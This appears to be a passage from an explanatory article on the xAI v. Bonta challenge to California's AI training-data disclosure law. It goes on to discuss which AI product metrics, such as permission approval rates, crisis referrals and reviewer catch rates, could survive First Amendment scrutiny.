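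On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models. He applied intermediate scrutiny rather than *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only in cases about misleading advertising. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning its First Amendment claim.

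The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The company argued that even a partial account of its data sources could help rivals. California's lawyers answered that xAI had not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. One judge, Danielle Forrest, asked the state where its power to demand information would end.

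The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief in support of California, argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products (*Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*). A coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups joined another supporting brief (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, *xAI LLC v. Bonta*, 2026).

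AB 2013 remains in force during the appeal, and both OpenAI and xAI have published summaries. These mostly list broad categories, such as public internet data and data from users, so they reveal few secrets but give readers little information. An approval rate or a count of blocked actions would be harder to describe so vaguely if the law defined it precisely.

### Which product metrics could survive in court

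Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, and to connect each disclosure to a product people might use or buy. The number of permission requests and the share that users accepted meet both conditions. Reporting these figures for Claude Code would not require Anthropic to give an opinion.

Crisis-referral counts are also relatively safe, because whether the chatbot showed a hotline number is a matter of fact. Washington and California also let each company choose its own detector, so the company doesn't have to adopt the state's view of who is at risk.

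A catch rate depends more on how the law defines it, because deciding which actions are "dangerous" requires judgment. Turan's reviewers agreed only moderately about which agent actions were risky. A law could avoid much of this problem by requiring companies to report how many of 500 specified commands their reviewer blocked. That number would be a fact about a test, and few people would see a command that wipes a database as a political issue.

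Estimates of how many users are psychotic or emotionally dependent on a chatbot would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge. The clinicians OpenAI hired often disagreed, so a company could plausibly say that the state was forcing it to take a side in a medical dispute. The America First Policy Institute's proposal to publish results on "ideological neutrality" would be even riskier, because political bias is the kind of subject on which the Ninth Circuit has protected companies' opinions.

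The figure that is easiest to defend as a fact is not always the most useful. Usefulness also matters under intermediate scrutiny, because a state would have to show that the disclosure directly advances its goal. A company could argue that an approval rate does not do this because customers can't interpret it on its own. The state would have a stronger case if it also required the catch rate and false-positive rate on a fixed test, which customers could use to decide how much to supervise an agent.

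How a disclosure is presented could also matter in court. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are more cautious about disclosures that portray a product as harmful than about those that explain how it works. A table of test results on a company's website would therefore probably be legally safer than a warning that users must read before every session.

Legislators can also draft a law so that part of it survives if a court strikes down the rest. The Ninth Circuit sent AB 587 back to the trial court to decide which other provisions could stand without the disputed ones, and California courts normally keep the valid parts of a law that has a clause allowing this. A state that wanted both plain counts and more contested estimates could put them in separate sections and avoid sorting the counts into contested categories.
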